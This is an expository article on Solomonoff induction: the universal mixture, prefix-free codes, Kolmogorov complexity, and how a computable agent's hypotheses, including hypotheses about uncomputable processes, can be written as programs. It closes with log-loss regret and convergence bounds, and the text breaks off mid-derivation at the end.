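# Solomonoff Induction as a Model of a Computable Agent's Predictions

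## Solomonoff induction and the assumptions it makes

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting what comes next in a stream of data. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American researcher, outlined it in a technical report in 1960 and developed it in a journal paper in 1964. The method treats every computer program that could predict the data as a hypothesis, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and adjusts the weights as data come in. No program can compute its predictions exactly, so it serves mainly as an ideal. Computer scientists and philosophers ask how far real predictors fall short of this ideal, and whether the set of all programs covers every hypothesis a reasoner could hold.

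Solomonoff induction addresses the problem of predicting outcomes that arrive one at a time. For convenience the outcomes are bits, 0 or 1. (Richer data take several bits per observation.) A predictor is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next outcome, given the outcomes so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the predictor's probability for the whole sequence. A fair coin gives every sequence of length t the probability $2^{-t}$. An assignment of probabilities to sequences is a measure if the empty sequence gets 1 and, for every sequence x, the probabilities of x0 and x1 (x followed by a 0 or by a 1) add up to the probability of x.

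### Updating on evidence

A device prints bits, and there are two hypotheses about it: either each bit is a fair coin toss, or each bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Someone who thinks fair devices are more common might start with a prior that gives the fair hypothesis a weight of 0.8 and the biased one 0.2. The device then prints 1, 1, 1, which has probability 0.125 under the fair hypothesis and 0.729 under the biased one. Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observed bits under that hypothesis, so the weights become 0.1 and about 0.146. Dividing both by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, gives roughly 0.41 and 0.59. The biased hypothesis is now more probable, and the probability that the next bit is 1 has risen from 0.58 to 0.74. If the next bit is 0, the weight of the fair hypothesis rises to 0.77.

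A shorter way to get the same prediction is to average the two hypotheses once, at the start, using the prior weights. The average gives the run 111 a probability of 0.2458 and the run 1111 a probability of 0.1812, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.74 again. This division does the updating, so the weights don't need to be tracked separately. Solomonoff induction is the same calculation with a much longer list of hypotheses.

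Bayes's rule doesn't supply the list of hypotheses or their starting weights. Suppose the device alternates between printing 1 and 0. The two-hypothesis reasoner will come to favour the fair coin and go on predicting 0.5 forever, because a hypothesis missing from the list has a weight of zero, and multiplying zero by anything still gives zero. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the prevailing view among Bayesians as one of resignation on this point. On that view, rationality governs how people update a prior, but the prior itself is an assumption that nobody can ultimately justify. Solomonoff proposed putting every program on the list.

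### Programs, and a question that no program can settle

A program is a finite list of instructions that can be followed without judgement. The standard model of a device that follows one is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It uses a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on tapes of unlimited length. This simple model appears to capture every step-by-step procedure. Zvonkin and Levin's 1970 survey, *The Complexity of Finite Objects and the Development of the Concepts*, calls this claim Church's hypothesis and treats it as a generally accepted scientific hypothesis. It cannot be proved, because the idea of a step-by-step procedure is intuitive rather than formal. Something is computable if a program on such a machine can work it out given unlimited time and memory. A real number such as π is computable if a program can calculate it to any requested precision.

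Since a machine's rules are text, one machine can take the description of another as input and imitate it. A machine that can imitate all the others this way is universal. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which the universal machine reads the description of a machine T, followed by any input, and outputs what T would have produced from that input.

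Some programs never stop. A program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture stops if there is one and otherwise runs forever, and watching it run for a trillion steps doesn't reveal which. The halting problem is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. No program solves it. Suppose a program H did. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever", so H is wrong about D in either case.

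A halting oracle is a device that always correctly determines whether a program halts. One can define and reason about such a device without contradiction, provided it is not itself a program. In the comments under Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), a reader called gjm pointed out that machines with extra powers of this kind have a halting problem of their own, about machines like themselves, and that the same sort of argument shows they cannot solve it.

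### The universal mixture

There are two standard ways to build Solomonoff's prior. They look quite different and come to the same thing.

The first starts from random input. Take a machine that reads its input one bit at a time, writes its output one bit at a time, and can never take back a bit it has written. (The technical term is a monotone machine.) Feed it the tosses of a fair coin. What is the chance that its output begins with a given sequence x? A toy machine with only four programs shows how the sum works:

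| Input begins with | Chance | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | prints 1s forever |
| 10 | 1/4 | prints 010101… forever |
| 110 | 1/8 | copies the rest of its input to the output |
| 111 | 1/8 | prints a single 1, then nothing more |

The output begins with 1 if the input begins with 0 (chance 1/2), with 111 (chance 1/8), or with 110 and then a 1 to copy (chance 1/16). The total is 11/16. The same calculation gives 17/32 for the output 11 and 1/32 for the output 10. After a first 1, the predicted probability of another 1 is therefore 17/32 divided by 11/16, or about 0.77. After three 1s it is 0.985, because the only remaining alternative to an input beginning with 0 is the copying program, whose chance of producing the output halves with each additional 1.

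Now replace the toy with a universal machine U, which has a program for everything that any machine can do. The probability that its output begins with x is the universal mixture, written M:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the programs p that make U print something beginning with x, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of p in bits. To avoid counting the same coin tosses twice, the sum includes only minimal programs, those that produce x only once U has read their last bit. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. The probability that y comes next after x is again a ratio, M(xy)/M(x). *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) puts this ratio at the centre of its account of Solomonoff's work. The ideal predictor that uses this formula is called a Solomonoff inductor.

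If every string counted as a program and a string of n bits had weight $2^{-n}$, the $2^n$ strings of each length would contribute 1 in total, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The sum stays finite if the programs form a prefix-free code, which is a set of codewords none of which is the beginning of another. The four codewords in the table are an example. With such a code, a machine can detect where a codeword ends without a separator. A random stream of bits begins with a given codeword of length ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. No stream can begin with two different codewords, so these events exclude one another and their probabilities add up to at most 1. This bound on the sum of the weights is Kraft's inequality. A simple way to construct a prefix-free code is to write every bit of a string twice and finish with 01, so that 101 becomes 11001101. This takes two bits more than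 double the original length, and more efficient codes exist.

The second construction mixes hypotheses directly instead of using coin tosses, as in the example with the two weights. The toy machine's four codewords correspond to four hypotheses ("always 1", "alternating from 0", "fair coin", and "one 1 and then silence") with prior weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their weighted average gives a probability of 11/16 that the first bit is 1, as before.

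The last of those four is a slightly odd hypothesis, though. It gives the sequence 1 a probability of 1, and then gives nothing to either 10 or 11. It is a semimeasure: like a measure, except that the probabilities of a sequence's continuations may add up to less than its own, because some programs stop producing output. It would be tidier to leave such programs off the list. But picking out the ones that will go on printing forever is a task of the same kind as the halting problem, and no program can even produce a complete list of the well-behaved ones with none of the others mixed in. So they stay in, and the universal mixture is a weighted sum over all lower semicomputable semimeasures:

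$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x), \qquad w_i > 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i \le 1$$

Lower semicomputable means that a program can approximate the value from below, without anyone knowing how close the approximation is. M can be approximated this way by running all the programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight to a running total once its output begins with x. The total never goes down and it approaches M(x), but one can never rule out that a short program that has printed nothing so far is about to print x and add a large amount. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states that M is lower semicomputable but not computable, and that it is only a semimeasure.

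For decades textbooks treated the two constructions as interchangeable because each is at least a constant fraction of the other. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the stronger result that they define exactly the same class of priors, apart from a technicality about the value at the empty sequence. The first direction shows that a universal machine's output distribution is a mixture. Every program that makes the machine print anything consists of a codeword for some machine followed by an input for that machine. When the sum over programs is grouped by codeword, each group is one semimeasure times the weight of its codeword. The other direction starts from any suitable list of weights and splits each weight into powers of two, so that 3/8 becomes 1/4 plus 1/8. A known theorem then guarantees a prefix-free code with codewords of matching lengths,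 here two bits and three bits, and a universal machine that uses this code has the original mixture as its output distribution.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, but most strings have none much shorter than themselves because there are too few short programs. By the counting argument in Zvonkin and Levin, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The shortest program contributes the largest single term to M(x), so $2^{-K(x)}$ is a rough guide to M(x), and in this sense M favours simple data. The complexity of a semimeasure ν, written K(ν), is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. A common choice of weights in the second construction is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, as in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*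 (2009). No program computes K. If one did, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million, which would contradict that string's high complexity.

Complexity also gives a lower bound on how much probability M loses. Wood and colleagues proved that after any sequence of n bits, the lost fraction is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. This is because any program that prints a sequence can be modified to stop after the first n bits, which makes it longer by roughly the K(n) bits needed to specify n.

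### Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Levin

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he got to know the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to base probability on pure logic. At the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, he argued that predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning didn't fit the format that his colleague John McCarthy had in mind for all mathematical problems. He gave his solution to this problem in the report of November 1960, where he handled the infinite sum described above with an ad hoc discount on long strings. According to Gács and Vitányi, the report went to every Air Force contractor with even a vague interest in the subject.

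Four years later, Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) presented four models of prediction. In one of them, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. In the abstract, Solomonoff describes the investigations as informal, with few rigorous results, and leaves open whether all four models are equivalent. Kolmogorov independently arrived at the idea of complexity through his interest in randomness and information. He publicised Solomonoff's earlier work when he learned of it, and Solomonoff recalled in *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning* that for years his discoveries were much better known in the Soviet Union than in the United States.

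Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied the clean definitions. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* traces semimeasures to his 1970 survey with Zvonkin. Levin also showed that, for any lower semicomputable semimeasure, M gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the semimeasure gives it. Later theorems about M rely heavily on this property. Solomonoff welcomed all of this except the lost probability. He preferred to rescale M at each step so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1 (in the toy example, 17/22 and 1/22 become 17/18 and 1/18), and he had a long technical argument with Levin about it.

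### What the method assumes

Five assumptions go into the standard version.

1. The data form a single string of symbols. This is less restrictive than it sounds, since Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that one can recast any problem of inductive inference, including classification and regression, as predicting how a sequence continues.
2. Somebody has fixed a reference machine before the data arrive. Another universal machine would give the same programs different lengths and so different weights, and how much that matters is a dispute of its own.
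3. Computation is free. The sum for M has infinitely many terms, and some of the programs in it run forever without printing anything.
4. The predictor stands apart from what it predicts. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* uses the term "passive" for settings like this, where taking an umbrella has no effect on the weather; a doctor whose treatment may kill the patient is in a different position.
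5. The hypotheses are the ones that programs can express, meaning the lower semicomputable semimeasures and nothing else.

The fifth is the one that matters most for what follows, and people mean two different things by it.

The assumption can be read as a claim that the data come from a computable process, possibly with some randomness in it. Wood and colleagues take it roughly this way, as an expectation that a Turing machine can compute or at least approximate the environment. If the claim is true, M predicts very well. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are coin tosses. M's predictions approach certainty on the even-numbered bits and 1/2 on the odd-numbered ones, which is the best any predictor could do. But the claim may be false, and Sterkenburg thinks it is hard to evaluate, since it amounts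 to holding that nature produces only computably generated sequences.

On the other reading, the assumption is about methods of prediction. Any forecasting method that a person or a machine could follow is a program, so M only needs to predict about as well as any program does, whatever process produces the data.

The difference between the two matters for something like a halting oracle. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's dialogue, CronoDAS, called such devices a blind spot of Solomonoff induction because it gives them probability zero, then added that no computable prediction algorithm can predict a halting oracle's output either. The blind spot is an objection if the assumption is about the world, but if the assumption is about methods, the fact that all computable algorithms share this limitation is a defence. Whether the defence works depends on what a computable agent is doing when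 it seriously considers that the box in front of it is a halting oracle, and in particular on whether a program could do the same.

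## Writing a hypothesis as a program that outputs probabilities

A computable agent that takes a hypothesis H seriously works out, among other things, what it should expect to see if H is true. A program can work this out too, whatever H is about. Building the program takes five steps.

1. Fix the experiment. This means settling what the agent will observe, in what order, and when an observation counts as finished.
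2. List the possible outcomes and give each one a symbol. A coin needs two symbols. A device that prints text is more awkward, because its replies could have any length. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, handles this case by setting a maximum length and a rule that forces every reply to end by then, which makes the list of possible replies finite (if enormous).
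3. State H in any language the agent understands. English will do.
4. For every finite run of outcomes, find out how probable the agent would consider each possible next outcome if H were true.
5. Write a program that takes the run as input and returns those probabilities. None of them may be negative, and they must add up to 1.

A program can reproduce the reasoning of a computable agent. The program in step 5 can therefore start a fresh copy of the agent for each question, show it H and the outcomes so far, and output the copy's answer. This avoids putting infinitely many questions to a person, which step 4 seems to require and nobody could do. The program contains H only as text for the copy to read. In simple cases, a much shorter program outputs the same probabilities without containing H.

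### From single predictions to whole sequences

The program returns one prediction at a time, and the chain rule of probability turns these into probabilities for whole sequences. If $p(a \mid x)$ is the program's probability for outcome a after the run x, define

$$\mu_H(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n) = p(x_1)\; p(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots p(x_n \mid x_1 \dots x_{n-1})$$

and give the empty sequence the probability 1. To see that this is a measure, extend a run x by each possible next outcome and add up the results. The sum is $\mu_H(x)$ times the sum of the program's outputs after x, and those add up to 1, so the total is $\mu_H(x)$ again. The measure is computable as well, since it takes finitely many runs of the program and some multiplication.

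This construction works for any next-step probabilities, including foolish ones. It ignores the agent's direct opinions about longer runs, which may conflict with those probabilities. For example, an agent might give heads a probability of 2/3 on every toss, whatever came before, but say when asked that two heads in a row has a probability of 1/2. The next-step probabilities imply 4/9, so the construction uses 4/9.

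For an example with numbers, suppose that under H a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, independently on each toss. The program ignores its input and always returns 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails. A vaguer hypothesis, H′, is that the coin has some fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely at the start. H′ doesn't name a probability for the next toss, but an agent can derive one. After h heads in n tosses it is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Here are both programs on the same five tosses:

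| Toss | Outcome | Probability under H | Product so far | Probability under H′ | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | heads | 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | tails | 1/3 | 4/27 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 4 | heads | 2/3 | 8/81 | 3/5 | 1/20 |
| 5 | tails | 1/3 | 8/243 | 1/3 | 1/60 |

H gives the sequence a probability of about 0.033 and H′ about 0.017. A fair coin would give it 1/32, or about 0.031, so these five tosses hardly distinguish H from a fair coin. Unlike the program for H, the program for H′ learns from earlier tosses. After ten heads in ten tosses, it returns a probability of 11/12 for another head. A hypothesis's program can include an entire process of inquiry, provided the agent could carry it out.

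Probabilities for finite runs also determine the probabilities of many claims about infinite sequences. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses a theorem of Carathéodory to extend the finite probabilities to a unique probability measure over sets of infinite sequences. Under H, for example, the share of heads tends to 2/3 with probability 1.

Vovk (2009), in *Prequential probability*, notes that every rule for forecasting bits determines a unique measure, but that a measure determines a unique rule only if every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that under H the coin has two heads, and it lands tails. The product is now zero and remains zero whatever the program returns next, so many different programs share the same measure. Sterkenburg, borrowing an image from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, describes the predictor as going "into a coma" at this point. This does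 little harm in a mixture, because the mixture can still use the other predictors.

### Hypotheses about things no program can produce

The five steps allow H to describe something uncomputable. Suppose a radio telescope picks up a signal whose bits come in pairs. Under H, the first bit of each pair comes from a physical process that no program could reproduce, and the second bit repeats the first. An agent that believes this and knows nothing more about the process gives each first bit a probability of 1/2 and is certain of each second bit. A program of a few lines can output these probabilities. At odd positions it returns 1/2 for either bit, and at even positions it returns 1 for a bit that matches the previous one and 0 for a bit that doesn't. It gives the run 001111 a probability of 1/8, compared with 1/64 under a fair coin, and gives 001110 a probability of zero.

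So a belief in something uncomputable can have content that evidence could refute, and a short program can carry all of that content. The uncomputable part of H leaves no mark on the program because the agent has no way to use it. (An agent that knew more about the process would need a longer program. A halting oracle is a case of this kind, since some programs obviously stop at once.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, drew the general conclusion in May 2009, in an online discussion with Wei Dai and Abram Demski. Demski had objected that Solomonoff's prior assumes a computable universe, although an uncomputable one is at least conceivable. Dai (2009) opened the discussion by agreeing with him in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Yudkowsky replied that the prior is meant to beat any computable probability distribution that someone could put over the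 universe, not to assume that the universe is computable. He argued that people who reason about a system they believe to be uncomputable are still reasoning computably, so their "ratiocinations appear somewhere in Solomonoff induction". His argument also depends on the fact that M never does much worse overall than any program on its list.

Dai conceded much of this the next day, agreeing that a computable human couldn't beat Solomonoff's prior in a prediction game and that coming to believe in uncomputable physics wouldn't seem to help. But Dai suggested that if people could augment themselves with a device that uses uncomputable physics and "start thinking uncomputable thoughts", the person and the device together might amount to an extended agent with an uncomputable prior.

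One answer is to count the device's outputs as observations. The person's predictions are then still a computable function of what they have observed, and the program receives those outputs along with everything else. But M has to receive them too. If only the person can see them, the person has more data than M, and M may well predict worse.

Christopher King later noted that the argument rests on Church's hypothesis, which covers methods of reasoning, and not on the much bolder claim that nature is computable. On this reading, the programs that serve as hypotheses in Solomonoff induction are maps, and a program can be a useful map even if no program could generate the territory. Sterkenburg quotes a similar quip from the statistician Schervish, who said in 1985 that, as far as he knew, the computability restrictions that apply to statisticians don't hamper nature.

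On King's reading, hypotheses are methods of prediction, so someone using the idea informally to predict what a friend will say next would look for the simplest methods that have worked so far. This is much closer to what people do than looking for the simplest models of the entire universe that fit the friend's past remarks, as one should if hypotheses are worlds. King's reading still includes those models, since simulating a universe and reading off the answer is itself a method.

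### Choosing experiments, waiting for answers and rounding

So far the agent has only watched, but often it also chooses what to try, such as which coin to toss or which question to type into a machine. The program then takes these choices as additional input and returns probabilities only for the outcomes. Suppose that under H, coin A lands heads with probability 2/3 and coin B with probability 1/4. The agent tosses A, then B, then A again, and sees heads, tails, heads. The probability of these outcomes given these choices is 2/3 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3.

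Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write such a probability as $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, where the a's are the agent's actions and the e's are what it perceives after each one. The double bar means that the first t perceptions may depend on the first t actions but not on later ones, whereas an ordinary conditional probability would allow later actions to affect the probability of earlier perceptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same notation and likewise stresses that it respects the order in time.

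Leaving the agent's choices out of the product is harmless, as Suwandi's setup shows. If the agent chooses based only on its history, each choice has the same probability given that history under every hypothesis about the environment, so that probability cancels when the agent compares hypotheses with Bayes's rule. The agent therefore learns about the coins only from the outcomes. If it had picked each coin by a fair toss, the full record of choices and outcomes would have a probability of 1/24 instead of 1/3, but its probability under every rival hypothesis about the coins would also be eight times smaller.

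The alternative is to merge actions and outcomes into one stream and predict both. Wyeth and Hutter found that this can fail even in a very simple environment, where each outcome is a copy of the action just before it. For some sequences of actions, the probability M gives to the next outcome matching never converges to 1, because each program now predicts the actions too, so the actions shift the weights. A mixture of programs that take the actions as input avoids this problem. It gives an unbroken run of matches at least some fixed positive probability, however long the run is, so its probability that the next outcome will match must converge to 1. The sequences of actions that cause the failure must be uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether an agent guided by M would ever produce one. Still, conditioning on the actions is clearly safer for modelling what an agent expects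 under H.

The same method covers information that the agent uses but doesn't have to predict. Vovk's example is a meteorologist who forecasts rain using temperature and wind data. The program can take this data as input before each forecast.

If the device might never reply, the experiment needs an extra outcome such as "no reply within an hour". The agent's own reasoning may also never finish, for example because it is searching for a proof that doesn't exist. The program can then set a time limit and, if the search hasn't ended after an hour, return whatever probability the agent would act on at that point. Sterkenburg makes a related point about predictors that one can only approximate. Nobody can wait forever for better approximations, so somebody has to decide when to use the current one. If a computable procedure makes these decisions, the resulting predictor is computable too. A computable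 agent can only make them with a computable procedure.

The construction still works without a time limit, but a program that gives no output after some run yields a semimeasure instead of a measure. A program may also keep raising its estimates without ever indicating that it has finished. The products of those estimates also only rise, so the result is lower semicomputable, and M includes it as long as the estimates never add up to more than 1. If an agent's estimates keep moving up and down indefinitely, M is not guaranteed to include the result unless the agent sets itself a deadline.

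There is some dispute about what the lost probability means. Suwandi reports that Wyeth and Hutter distinguish two interpretations. It could be the probability that the interaction ends, or it could reflect the predictor's ignorance of what comes next. Sterkenburg finds the first hard to reconcile with the idea that any prediction problem can be encoded in bits, because the end of the universe, if it is a possible outcome, could have its own symbol. An agent that has to act on H can avoid the question by using both such a symbol and a time limit.

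The last choice concerns rounding. If the exact probability is 2/3 and the program returns 0.667, the damage is slight, and it would take nearly three million tosses, on average, for the exact program to pull ahead by a factor of two. Rounding a small probability down to zero is far worse, because the outcome may then occur and wipe out the whole product. Rounding more finely as the data accumulate is safer. If in round t the program never lowers a probability by more than the fraction $1/(t+1)^2$, every sequence keeps at least half of its exact probability, however long it gets, because

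$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac12.$$

Dai raised a harder case later in the 2009 discussion. Suppose someone believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), where BB(100) is the longest running time of any program of size 100 that eventually stops. This probability is a definite number, and the person can prove that it is tiny but can't calculate it. Demski proposed calling such a distribution incompletely specified, since the person's logic proves only some facts about it. A program that has to return the probability's digits must use a computable number instead. Dai thought 1/BB(100) could reasonably count as the person's actual belief, and argued that it could guide a bet.

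### What the program leaves out

The program returns probabilities on the assumption that H is true, so it does not include how probable the agent considers H. An agent that divides its belief between H and a few rivals predicts with a weighted average of their programs' probabilities, which a single program can also compute. That mixed program is the one to compare with M when assessing how well the agent as a whole predicts. The weights in M do not depend on the agent's opinions.

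The construction also makes it hard to compute the probability of an event with no deadline, such as "a 0 will appear eventually". Suppose two programs predict a stream that has contained only 1s so far. After n ones, the first program assigns a probability of $1/(n+2)^2$ to a 0, and the second assigns $1/(n+2)$. After 98 ones these are 0.0001 and 0.01, so both programs assign a high probability to another 1. But the first implies that the 1s go on forever with probability 1/2 (by the infinite product above), while the second implies that a 0 is certain to appear at some point. Computing the probability of "eventually" from the program requires multiplying infinitely many outputs, which no program can do in general.

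An agent could also hold an opinion about whether a 0 will eventually appear that doesn't follow from its step-by-step predictions. Carathéodory's theorem shows that the predictions determine this opinion only for agents who accept that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up in the same way as those of finitely many. Some philosophers and statisticians reject this rule. Their opinions about such events may be consistent, but the program can't represent them.

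The program also omits what the hypothesis means, which is the hardest omission to accept. For the signal with paired bits, one agent might believe that an uncomputable process produces the signal, while another believes that someone is tossing a fair coin and transmitting each result twice. Both hypotheses give the same probabilities, so the construction represents them with the same program.

A reader of King's argument objected that a human can say "suppose the world is uncomputable", and asked how a program could express that. King replied that a program could do it the same way a human does, and that the language model GPT-4 could already state such a supposition. The reader still objected, because a language model writes English, whereas the instructions in one of Solomonoff's programs are for operations like adding 1 to a register. If the program uses rounded numbers, nothing in it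 shows whether they approximate a world of exact real numbers or whether the world itself is rounded. Human scientists also have to work with limited mathematics, but they can explain in words what it is meant to represent.

The reader is right that one can't read a theory of the world off a program's instructions, but a program can also produce the scientist's explanation. Suppose the experiment includes asking the scientist what the numbers stand for. If the scientist is computable, some program gives the same forecasts and the same explanation in the same circumstances. So whatever a computable human says or predicts using the supposition, some program says or predicts too. The program may still lack whatever makes the scientist's words refer to the world. That is a serious question, but it isn't about computability. It arises equally for neurons, whose firings don't come with an explanation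 either.

A more practical version of the worry is that uncomputable concepts are useful even to computable reasoners. Demski's blog post *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* (2007) notes that physicists and mathematicians routinely work with models that are definable but not computable. A second post, *The Importance of Uncomputable Models* (2009), argues that people and computers both benefit from models with "holes", meaning sensible questions that no computation can definitively answer. It does not claim that people think in ways computers can't. For example, a soap bubble, a planet and a grasshopper all tend to return to the same state after a disturbance, but determining whether a process settles down in the long run is, in general, harder than determining whether a program halts. People rarely try to answer that question. They assume that what has settled before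 will settle again, which avoids a great deal of detailed calculation. Demski admits that in practice people care about whether things settle quickly, which is computable, and calls this probably the weakest point of the argument.

All of this is consistent with the program model, since a program that reproduces the agent's reasoning also reproduces its shortcuts. But it suggests that someone who wants to build a good reasoner may need to know which concepts the reasoner uses, and the list of output probabilities doesn't contain them.

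*Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (Dai, 2010) goes further and claims that an agent with a prior based on Turing machines could never realise that its prior is wrong, as Dai thinks humans have. Whether this is true depends on what "realise" means. Some program in the mixture makes the same predictions as a human who has reached that conclusion, and it gains weight if those predictions are good, but no part of M represents the conclusion itself. Demski wanted a prior that was explicit in this way and would recognise a halting oracle as such given enough evidence, but accepted that any such prior would need a computable approximation in practice and so couldn't strictly dominate Solomonoff's.

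## Comparing the program with the universal mixture

The program for H and the universal mixture M both output probabilities, so their predictions on the same data can be compared by log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the outcome that happened loses $-\log_2 p$ bits in that round. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2, ten bits for 1/1024, and infinite for 0. Other scoring rules matter for some decisions, but log loss is convenient because logarithms turn products into sums. A program's total loss on a sequence x, summed over all rounds, is therefore $-\log_2 \mu(x)$.

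The regret of M relative to the program is M's total loss minus the program's. It can be negative, since M may do better.

### A bound that holds on every sequence

M is a weighted sum of semimeasures, and the program's measure $\mu$ is one of them, with some weight w. None of the other terms is negative. So for every finite sequence x,

$$M(x) \ge w\,\mu(x).$$

This property is dominance, and the regret bound takes only a few more lines. M's predictions are the ratios $M(x_1 \dots x_t)/M(x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$. When they are multiplied together, everything cancels except the last numerator and the first denominator, which is M's value at the empty sequence. That value is at most 1, so M's total loss $L_M(x)$ is at most $-\log_2 M(x)$. Writing $L_\mu(x)$ for the program's total loss,

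$$L_M(x) - L_\mu(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 M(x) + \log_2 \mu(x) \;=\; \log_2 \frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)} \;\le\; -\log_2 w.$$

If $\mu(x)$ is zero, the program's loss is infinite and there is nothing to prove. This completes the argument, which Sterkenburg gives for mixtures in general. It works for any countable list of predictors with positive weights, and computability only determines which predictors are on the list.

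Suppose the program's weight is $2^{-100}$. Then M loses at most 100 bits more than the program, however long the data go on. Over 10,000 rounds that is 0.01 bits a round, so M's probability for the actual outcome is, on geometric average, at least 99.3% of the program's. Over a million rounds it is 0.0001 bits a round. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, note that for every version of M the weights are $2^{-K(\mu)}$ up to a constant factor. So M loses at most roughly as many bits more than H as there are in the shortest program for H's predictions.

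The toy machine with four programs shows the bound at work. Its fair-coin hypothesis has a weight of 1/8, so the mixture can fall at most 3 bits behind a fair coin. Here are both on the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1:

| Round | Outcome | Mixture's probability | Mixture's loss | Coin's loss | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11/16 | 0.54 | 1 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 17/22 | 0.37 | 1 | −1.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/34 | 5.09 | 1 | 3.00 |
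| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1 | 3.00 |

The mixture is ahead for two rounds because "always 1" has a large weight. The 0 rules out that hypothesis, and the mixture loses five bits at once. Only the fair coin is left, so the two predictors agree from then on and the regret stays at exactly 3 bits.

### Why an adversary can't break the bound

The proof does not depend on where x came from, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses x. An adversary who knew M's exact probabilities could always choose a next bit to which M gives at most 1/2, because the two probabilities add up to at most 1. M would then lose at least one bit per round, or at least 10,000 bits in 10,000 rounds, which is no better than guessing. But the bound implies that the adversary can make M do badly only by choosing a sequence on which every short program does almost as badly. If M has lost 10,000 bits, for example, a program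 with weight $2^{-100}$ has lost at least 9,900.

The adversary can't be a program. If it were, another program could compute its choices in advance and predict every bit with no loss. M's total loss could then never exceed a constant fixed by that second program, whereas the adversary makes M's loss grow by at least one bit per round.

Someone could choose the program to compare with M after seeing the data. A program that contains all 10,000 bits has zero loss on them. But such a program is typically about 10,000 bits long, so its weight is around $2^{-10{,}000}$ and the bound allows M's loss to be about 10,000 bits higher than the program's.

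The signal with paired bits is a better test of what the bound means for H. Suppose the first bit of each pair comes from an uncomputable process, and the short program for H has a weight of $2^{-300}$. After a million bits, the program has lost 500,000 bits, one for each pair. M has lost at most 500,300, while a fair coin has lost the full million. No step of this calculation requires the source to be computable.

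### A second guarantee, for computable sources

Log loss compares M with other predictors. One might also want to know whether M's probabilities get close to the true ones, which only makes sense if there are true ones. Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which he published in 1978, assumes that the data come from a computable measure $\mu$. Write $x_{<t}$ for the outcomes before round t, and $\mathbf{E}_\mu$ for an average over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce, weighted by their probabilities. Then

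$$\mathbf{E}_\mu \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \Big( M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t}) \Big)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12 \ln \frac1w \;\approx\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu).$$

If the shortest program for $\mu$ is 1,000 bits long, the expected total squared error over the infinite future is at most about 347. A round in which M's probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such rounds is at most about 34,700. For errors of 0.5 or more, the bound is about 1,390. Neither bound is small, but both are finite, and infinitely many rounds with smaller errors follow.

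Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, gives a proof for outcomes with any finite number of symbols. The idea is to average the regret bound over the sequences that $\mu$ produces. The bound holds on each sequence, so it holds for the average too, and M's expected regret relative to $\mu$ is at most $\ln(1/w)$ (using natural logarithms now). This expected regret splits into a sum over rounds. Each round contributes the relative entropy between the two predictions, which is how much one expects to lose by using the wrong probabilities. If the true probability of a 1 is y and the predicted probability is z, it comes to

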